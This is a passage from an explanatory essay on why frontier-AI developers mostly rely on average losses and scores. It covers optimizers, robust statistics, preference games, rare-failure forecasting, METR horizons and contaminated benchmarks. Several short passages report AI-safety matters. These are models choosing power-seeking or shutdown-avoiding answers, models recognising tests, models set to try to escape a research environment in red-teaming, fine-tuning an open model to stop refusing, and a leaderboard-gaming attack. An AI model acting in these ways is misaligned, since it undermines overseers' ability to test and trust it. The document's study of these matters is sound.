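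The practical effect of this failure depends on the sequence of gradients. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values used for all three of those models, Adam fails on the three-round cycle only if C is between 2 and about 2.003, and the regret is then less than 0.002 per round. Rare large gradients can cause much more regret. If the gradient is 200 in one round out of 100 and −1 in the others, the average gradient is 1.01 and the best choice is again −1. Adam with the same settings moves towards 1, with a regret of about 2 per round.

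*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that in the 2018 counterexamples, the problem is chosen after Adam's parameters are fixed. Developers instead start with a problem and tune the optimizer to it, and Adam can converge when its parameters are chosen this way. This is a fair defence of using Adam, but it provides no guarantee against an adversary who knows the algorithm before choosing the problem.

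The error did little to reduce Adam's popularity. Heilman and Mohanty write that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still credits Adam with √T regret. Regret theory did influence Adam, which took its division by a root of squared gradients from AdaGrad. But Adam's users did not need the guarantee, and they usually use it to minimize an average loss.

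### Shampoo, Muon and schedule-free methods

AdaGrad also has a full version that tracks how the gradients of different parameters vary together. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this would require a matrix with about 280 trillion entries. Shampoo replaces it with two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, *L* for the rows and *R* for the columns, which accumulate GGᵀ and GᵀG for each gradient matrix *G*. Its update is

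$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}.$$

Shampoo's two inverse fourth roots together serve the same purpose as AdaGrad's inverse square root, so regret analysis shaped Shampoo at least indirectly. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that if Shampoo uses only the current gradient G, its update becomes UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. This decomposition splits G into separate directions with strengths listed in Σ, and the update gives every direction strength 1.

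Muon makes this kind of update directly. It keeps a moving average of the gradient, as Adam does, and uses a fast iterative method to bring all the singular values of that average close to 1. If the averaged gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, both entries of Muon's update are about 1, so the weights move about as far in the weak direction as in the strong one.

Muon is usually explained without an adversary. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, describes its update as the steepest-descent direction under a constraint on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch an input. Regret analysis doesn't justify Muon in general either, because Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample also applies to it. With one parameter and no momentum, Muon's update depends only on the gradient's sign, so it takes one step left and two steps right in every cycle,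 however large C is. *Matrix AdaGrad* (2026) starts from the theory instead and proves regret bounds for adaptive updates of whole matrices.

Developers usually lower the step size on a schedule that depends on when training will end. Xu groups schedule-free training with techniques for handling an unknown stopping time, and says it uses interpolation instead of a planned decay. Online-to-batch conversion also averages parameters, to turn a regret bound into a guarantee for a single model. Schedule-free methods are therefore more closely connected to regret theory than Muon is, but that connection alone does not show that the theory produced them.

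### Which optimizers current models use

AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was the standard optimizer for years. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes were instead trained with Muon for most of their weights. (Such models send each token to a few of many subnetworks.) Its examples are GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their recipes still lower the step size on a planned schedule, to about a tenth of its peak.

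These models still use Adam for some parameters. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the embeddings, prediction head and normalization weights, in runs of 32 and 33 trillion tokens. For the newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers applied Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights. They replaced Adam in the embeddings and prediction head with a method that needs less memory, but kept AdamW for normalization weights, biases and scaling factors.

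The published reasons for switching are practical. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, found that Muon and SOAP, a combination of Shampoo and Adam, consistently outperformed AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW degraded at very large batch sizes, while the other two remained stable with up to 100 million tokens per batch. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a small Portuguese model trained with a combination of AdamW and Muon. The combination was chosen after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens because the size of the gradient fluctuated less from step to step (0.077 against 0.191 on the paper's measure).

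The size of the advantage is uncertain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a claim that Muon reaches the same loss with about half the computation, but Xu concludes that no method improves on AdamW twofold in every setting. Khona and colleagues still call Adam-style optimizers the most common in language model pretraining. Closed laboratories may use other optimizers, and recipes for open models can't show whether they do.

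Of these methods, AdaGrad comes most clearly from regret analysis, and its descendants are used to train large models. The newest widely adopted optimizer is based less on that analysis than Adam was.

### Gradient clipping and Huber's ψ

GPT-3 and Llama 2 were trained with a limit of 1.0 on the length of the gradient. If *c* is the limit, clipping replaces a gradient *g* by

$$g\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

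For a single number, clipping at *c* is exactly Huber's ψ with *k* = *c*. When a model estimates a mean *t* under squared loss, the gradient for reading *x* is *t* − *x*. Clipping each reading's gradient before averaging gives the gradient of Huber's loss, so training converges to the Huber estimate.

Language model developers normally clip gradients after averaging them over a batch. Suppose the clipping threshold is 1, 999 examples have a gradient of 0.5, and one corrupt example has a gradient of −2,000. The average is −1.5, and clipping shortens it to −1, which still points the wrong way. Clipping each example first would give an average of about 0.5. Batch clipping limits how far one bad batch can move the parameters, but one bad example can still change the direction of the step.

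Clipping also protects Adam's moving averages, which Xu notes a rare spike can distort long after the batch that caused it. Researchers first adopted clipping for stability, to stop exploding gradients from ruining the training of recurrent networks. Unlike Huber, they did not derive the threshold from an assumed fraction of bad data. Kimi K2's developers similarly capped its attention scores, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another, to prevent sudden jumps in the loss.

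Clipping can bias the average gradient when the rare large gradients carry real information. In the earlier example with one gradient of 200 and 99 gradients of −1, clipping at 1 changes the average from 1.01 to −0.98, so ordinary gradient descent would also move in the wrong direction. Hampel's warning about average incomes applies here, since the largest values are part of what the average should measure.

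Theory also offers alternatives to clipping. *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2025) proves that unmodified AdaGrad has an expected regret of order

$$GD\sqrt{T} + \sigma D\,T^{1/p}$$

when the gradient noise has a finite *p*-th moment, with *p* between 1 and 2 and σ measuring the noise. For p = 1.5, where the variance may be infinite, regret grows like T^(2/3), so the average regret still tends to zero. Like most regret bounds, this one requires convex losses. For large models, clipping counts as an algorithm that robust statistics can explain. It is weak evidence that robust statistics influenced them.

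### The Huber loss in scaling laws

Developers did take Huber's loss directly into the planning of large training runs. Before an expensive run, they fit a formula to the results of smaller ones to decide how large the model should be and how much text to use. In the 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model, researchers at DeepMind predicted the loss from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D* by

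$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They chose the five constants to minimize the Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The threshold was 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. A run whose loss is 5% off the formula's prediction therefore influences the constants no more than one that is 0.1% off.

This is a very low threshold if typical runs have larger errors than that. If the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the threshold is 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 in Huber's solution for 5% contamination. By his formula, a threshold of 0.1 would be optimal if about 88% of the runs were contaminated. The fit would behave almost like a median, which protects well against a few failed runs but uses the information in clean runs less efficiently.

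*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the fit on a reconstructed subset of the original data, with the same loss and threshold. The new constants were about 1.82 for *E*, 482 for *A*, 2,085 for *B*, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97, with limited model size and limited data each contributing 0.08. Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the exponents imply that ten times as much computation is best used to train a model about 3.3 times larger on about 3.1 times as much text.

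*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) still uses the same loss and threshold, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Chinchilla approach widely used. Fitting the constants is a nonconvex problem, so the original procedure starts from each of 4,500 grid points and keeps the best result. Huber's loss does not help with constants that the data leave undetermined. In the 2026 fits for limited data, for example, a small change in an exponent could offset a change in a coefficient, much as *A* and α offset each other in the Chinchilla formula.

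Classical robust statistics is well suited to fitting scaling laws, because they have few parameters and are fitted to a modest number of runs, some of which may have gone wrong. It changes the objective used to fit the formula, while the model still trains on the average loss over tokens. Huber's minimax theorem does not cover the scaling-law fit, which is nonconvex.

### Preference training as a game

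Post-training has a more explicit connection to minimax. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict which ones people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Scores imply a consistent ranking, but a group's preferences may not form one.

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 20% rank them B, C, A and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A standard reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives A the highest score, because A wins most often. A language model that always answered A would still lose 60% of comparisons against one that always answered C.

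*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a game between two policies, which are rules for choosing answers. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, which some earlier work calls a von Neumann winner. In the example, the equilibrium is a mixture of 20% answer A, 20% answer B and 60% answer C. No rival can beat this mixture in more than half of comparisons.

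The worst case is taken only over rival policies. The probability P is still an average over people and prompts, so the game does not necessarily protect a minority. If 90% of people preferred A to every other answer, the equilibrium policy would always give A, however much the other 10% disliked it. Group DRO could produce a different answer if the 90% and the 10% were treated as separate groups.

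Practical versions add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), this gives the game a unique equilibrium, which the game-theoretic algorithms discussed in the paper are all designed to find. With ordinary no-regret play, only the average of the policies is sure to approach an equilibrium, and averaging many large language models is impractical. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is part of the work on methods whose latest policy converges. Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and use it for the actual update, which reduces cycling.

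*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the approach to work showing that the problem reduces to finding equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Later papers studied cases where the preference model is known or belongs to a finite class. These are results about objectives and algorithms, not accounts of how a widely deployed frontier model was trained. A developer that trained on such a game would be using a full minimax objective, but could still judge the resulting model by its average win rate.

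## Average scores, rare failures and reused test sets

Developers can judge a model by its average score whatever objective they trained it on. The share of wrong answers on a benchmark is an empirical risk, which estimates the model's error rate on all questions from the same source. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Even an exact estimate would not show whether the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of question or one group of users (as they were in rare groups in image tasks), or spread at random across all questions.

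### Eight tries at the same task

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and each try is independent. A company that lets the system pay eight invoices without checking them needs all eight to be right, which happens with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A mathematician who can check eight attempted proofs needs only one that works, and the probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.1⁸, which is practically 100%.

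The mean over a whole benchmark determines neither figure. The table compares two systems that both average 90%.

| System | Succeeds in all eight tries | Succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success on every task | 43% | almost 100% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If the system succeeds on task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the benchmark mean is the average of the *pᵢ*, and the share of tasks it completes in all *k* independent tries is the average of the *pᵢᵏ*. Since *pᵏ* is a convex function of *p*, this share is never lower than the mean raised to the power *k*. With a mean of 90%, the system completes between 43% and 90% of tasks in all eight tries, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

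METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5 attempting tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, its mean success rate is 50%. Given eight tries at each task, it would complete about 33% of the tasks every time and 67% at least once. For a system with a 50% chance on every task, those figures would be 0.4% and 99.6%. Running this agent again is therefore less useful than the mean suggests, but a user who knows which tasks it handles can rely on it more.

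### No failures in 1,000 tests

For rare failures, a test may contain no examples at all. If a system fails with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still gives it at least a 5% chance of passing them all is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible by this standard, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it. To rule out a failure rate above one in ten million with the same confidence, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

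The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the system's later use, so it doesn't apply when someone knows of a bad input and can supply it at will, as with a backdoor.

### METR's horizons for Claude Mythos Preview

The success rate that an evaluator requires can change a headline figure severalfold. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate as a function of this task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

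METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source from an aggregator, gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. On these figures, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a fifth.

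These two points are enough to draw the curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the task length, the predicted success rate is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

and horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours give b ≈ 0.84. The same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 70 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. There is also reason to doubt the curve at that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose at all, so an improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

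METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to the task and probably needed longer than someone familiar with the project.

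Uncertainty about those human times affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

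In November 2026, METR published a broader evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful.

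An average over tasks that a computer can score doesn't reveal this kind of weakness, however often each task is repeated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar criticism using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The two measures cover different work, so his comparison is better evidence of how well benchmark results transfer to ordinary work than of errors in METR's measurements.

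### Forecasting the worst query

Some researchers try to estimate the tail directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used the fact that a query that gets a harmless answer today may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether a failure occurred, while these probabilities also show how close each query came to causing one.

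Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

when *n* is large. The researchers estimated *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolated to larger *n*.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor each time *n* grows tenfold, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though a test with 1,000 queries would probably have found no failure.

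Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

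Unlikely failures add up, so the total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model thousands of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

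This method forecasts rare failures by assuming that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, which is an average-case assumption. Nobody in the experiments adapted queries to the model's answers. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests did. A popular model may receive billions of queries a day, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further.

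### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a more exact version of the problem. They formally specified a distribution of inputs and estimated how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token first. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

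One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution *q* that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{output}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output}\}\right].$$

If *q* makes an input 10,000 times more likely than *p* does, a failure on that input counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The researchers used the model's gradients to find a suitable *q*.

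Their other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output, so it can work without finding a single failure. In one version, they split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

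Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution. Wu and Hilton still consider fitting a distribution promising, because importance sampling fails when bad inputs are too hard to find. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also much like adversarial training, which has the same weakness. Wu and Hilton's evidence comes from small models and artificial text in which each token was drawn independently. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest outputs because they came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an output with a probability of one in a billion would have appeared only about four times.

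Later work extends these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for estimates of rare-event probabilities and a method that divides a rare event into stages. If each of eight stages has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, but no stage is hard to sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often an AI agent would produce a rare output in response to one fixed input, whereas Jones and colleagues studied how risk varies across many inputs.

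### The worst case for an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and an attacker can retrain it. A low rate of harmful answers from the released version is therefore poor evidence of safety.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what such an attacker could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained private versions of the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

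Overall, these versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, they generally did slightly better than the other open-weight models in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. An internal safety group at OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

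The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models, but the worst-case criterion did not change how OpenAI trained the released version. The estimate is also only a lower bound on the worst case, because a later attacker may have better data or methods. OpenAI used its strongest training techniques to reduce the chance that a later attack would do better, a sensible precaution that can't rule one out.

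### How a leaderboard can leak its answers

In the 2010s, theorists also worried that average scores would become unreliable as researchers reused the same test sets. A test score is an unbiased estimate of a model's average performance if the model was chosen without looking at the test set, but not if earlier test scores guided the choice. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 how such adaptive choices could make test results invalid, and proposed adding a little noise to the answers researchers get from the test set.

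Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack on leaderboards in the same year. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, about half will score above 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each question. Each set now agrees with the correct answers on about 50.4% of the questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Its expected score is about

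$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 60\%,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, *k* = 1,000 is the number of submissions and *n* = 10,000 is the number of questions. On new questions, the contestant would still score 50%. With 10,000 submissions, the score on the old test would rise to about 79%.

Choosing the best of 1,000 random sets without combining them would give only about 51.6%. Picking among *k* models fixed in advance gives an error of order √(ln k / n), while an adaptive contestant can raise it to order √(k/n).

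Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. One percentage point is two standard deviations on this test, so with a margin of that size, random submissions would hardly ever change the reported score, and the contestant would learn almost nothing about which sets to reverse. The leaderboard's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

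### Why the predicted overfitting hardly appeared

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether researchers had fitted their models to reused test sets. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Models did worse on the new images, but those that scored higher on the old test also scored higher on the new one, by an even larger margin. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the most recent models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

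A study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and bases the final ranking on their scores on another part, so a large gap between the two scores would reveal overfitting. The researchers found little evidence of overfitting in most contests.

These results are consistent with the theory, which describes what a contestant could do. Most contestants want a model that works, and they submit variations on a few good ideas instead of 1,000 random guesses. Similar models make similar mistakes, so their scores reveal less about individual answers. Worst-case theory predicted ordinary behaviour poorly, but neither study rules out cheating when the prize for a high score is large and submissions are unlimited.

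### When the test enters the training data

Language model evaluations face a more direct threat, because the test answers may be in the training data. A model can then learn them without anyone submitting anything to a leaderboard, so the Ladder offers no protection. The leak can also be much larger, since a score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions can take only 10,001 values and so reveals at most about 13 bits of information, while the full list of answers contains 10,000 bits.

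SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must fix a bug in the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create.

The audit used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems, so all three had seen some of the material, but this doesn't show how much it raised their scores. GPT-5.2's success on 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided is better evidence of the effect. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't mention,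 and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it. If all 31 successes depended on memorized information like this, they added 6.2 percentage points to the score. By comparison, the best published score had risen 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct fixes that did not use a specific implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem statement had not mentioned. If none of the 82 could be solved honestly, the highest honest score on the whole benchmark would be about 84%.

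These flaws would also distort a worst-case score, which needs cleaner data than a mean because a few bad items can dominate it. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and an evaluator who reported only accuracy on this hardest part would mostly be measuring defective tests. Mislabelled training examples cause the same problem in DRO.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

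## Explanations for the limited influence

Developers of frontier models use several algorithms with roots in the worst-case traditions, but they still train on average losses and mostly report average scores. There are at least five common explanations. A convincing explanation has to identify a difference between average-case and worst-case methods, because a weakness they share is no reason to prefer the average.

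### Bounds too loose to use

Many engineers came to distrust learning theory because its guarantees were too weak to help with any decision. The usual bounds hold for every model in a class at once, and deep networks form an enormous class. For example, there are 2^52,800,000 possible image networks with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters. If one is trained on 50,000 images, the standard bound for ERM over *N* models and *n* examples, √(ln N / 2n), allows its true error rate to exceed its training error by 1,900 percentage points.

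Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed that better ways of measuring the size of the class would not solve the problem. They trained a network of this size on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after giving every training image a random label. The network fitted all 50,000 labels but scored about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing. With the true labels, it also fitted every training image but scored about 86% on the test images, even without regularization. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the images must hold for both runs, so it must allow for a 90-point gap between training and test accuracy.

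One could instead consider only the networks that training produces. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where even this fails. In one of them, the two classes lie on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The trained network classifies almost all new points correctly. But if every training point moves straight across to the other sphere and takes that sphere's label, the network gets nearly all the moved points wrong. The moved points look like any other random sample, so a bound that holds for all typical samples and all the networks that training produces must also cover this network on the moved points. That makes the bound too loose to be useful.

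Later bounds avoid the problem by measuring how much information the trained network contains. If someone can describe the network in 10,000 bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, the same formula gives a gap of √(10,000 × ln 2 / 100,000), or 26 percentage points, for 50,000 examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied a related method to a network that sorts handwritten digits into two classes, and obtained an error bound of about 16%, compared with a measured error of about 3%. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) derived informative bounds for a compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

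Another explanation comes from analysis beyond the worst case. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on specially constructed problems, but people used it for decades. In the early 2000s, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little random noise to the problem makes the method's expected running time polynomial.

These replies came after practitioners had chosen their methods. Loose bounds explain why few engineers found the theorems persuasive, but not why they chose averages. The bounds in this dispute are guarantees for ERM, the average-case method, which developers adopted without useful guarantees, much as they adopted Adam, whose convergence proof was faulty. Reporting a model's accuracy in its worst language also requires no bound.

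### No list of what a general model will meet

DRO protects a model only against the distributions in its ambiguity set. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the seller knows the mean and variance of demand, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable description of its future use, which may include writing legal letters in Tamil and maintaining a company's servers. If the set contains every possible relation between inputs and answers, no learning method is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

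Writing the set as a list of groups soon becomes impractical. Fifty languages, 100 subjects, 20 kinds of task and 10 kinds of user make a million combinations, and testing each with 400 questions would take 400 million questions. Even then, if the model's true accuracy were 80% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 70% by chance, and a developer who trained on that group would be responding to sampling error.

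A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, so good results on a list of cases may not carry over to real use, however complete the list is. In its guidelines for reinforcement learning, as summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognize tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing, and discusses the shortcomings of each.

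However, an imperfect set can still help. Group DRO did far better than ERM on CelebA even when Sagawa and colleagues gave it imprecise groups. An adversary can also search for failures without a list of them or a probability distribution over them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using teams of the company's strongest models to try to break out of the research environment and reach the live internet.

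The lack of a defined uncertainty set is a good reason not to apply DRO to everything a chatbot does, but it doesn't explain why published recipes mostly use fixed proportions for the languages and sources in a pretraining corpus. Those groups already have labels, so developers could use a minimax rule. DoReMi's mixed record explains that choice more directly.

### Lost accuracy and extra computation

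Protecting a model against bad cases can make it worse in ordinary ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which no amount of data removes this conflict. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot reverse it. Many other features are each weakly related to the label but together determine it almost perfectly. The attacker can make these look like the other class by shifting each one slightly.

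If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary cases, it can be right on at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

of the attacked ones. In most attacked cases the strong feature is right and the weak features point the wrong way. To the classifier, such a case looks exactly like the one ordinary case in twenty where the strong feature is wrong. It must give the same answer to both, so it can be right about one only by being wrong about the other. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% in both settings.

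A similar trade-off occurs with real images. In 2018 Madry and colleagues reported that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered a network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under their attack from close to zero to 45.8%. Each training step first took seven gradient steps to find a damaging image, so training needed about eight times as many gradient computations. At the scale of a frontier model, that extra computation would be a very strong reason not to use adversarial training.

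Most of the methods that developers passed over have far smaller drawbacks. Group DRO adds little to running time and lowered average accuracy only slightly in most of Sagawa and colleagues' tests, and DoReMi's two small models needed far less computation than the large model. Developers have accepted greater drawbacks for other protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers, and reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

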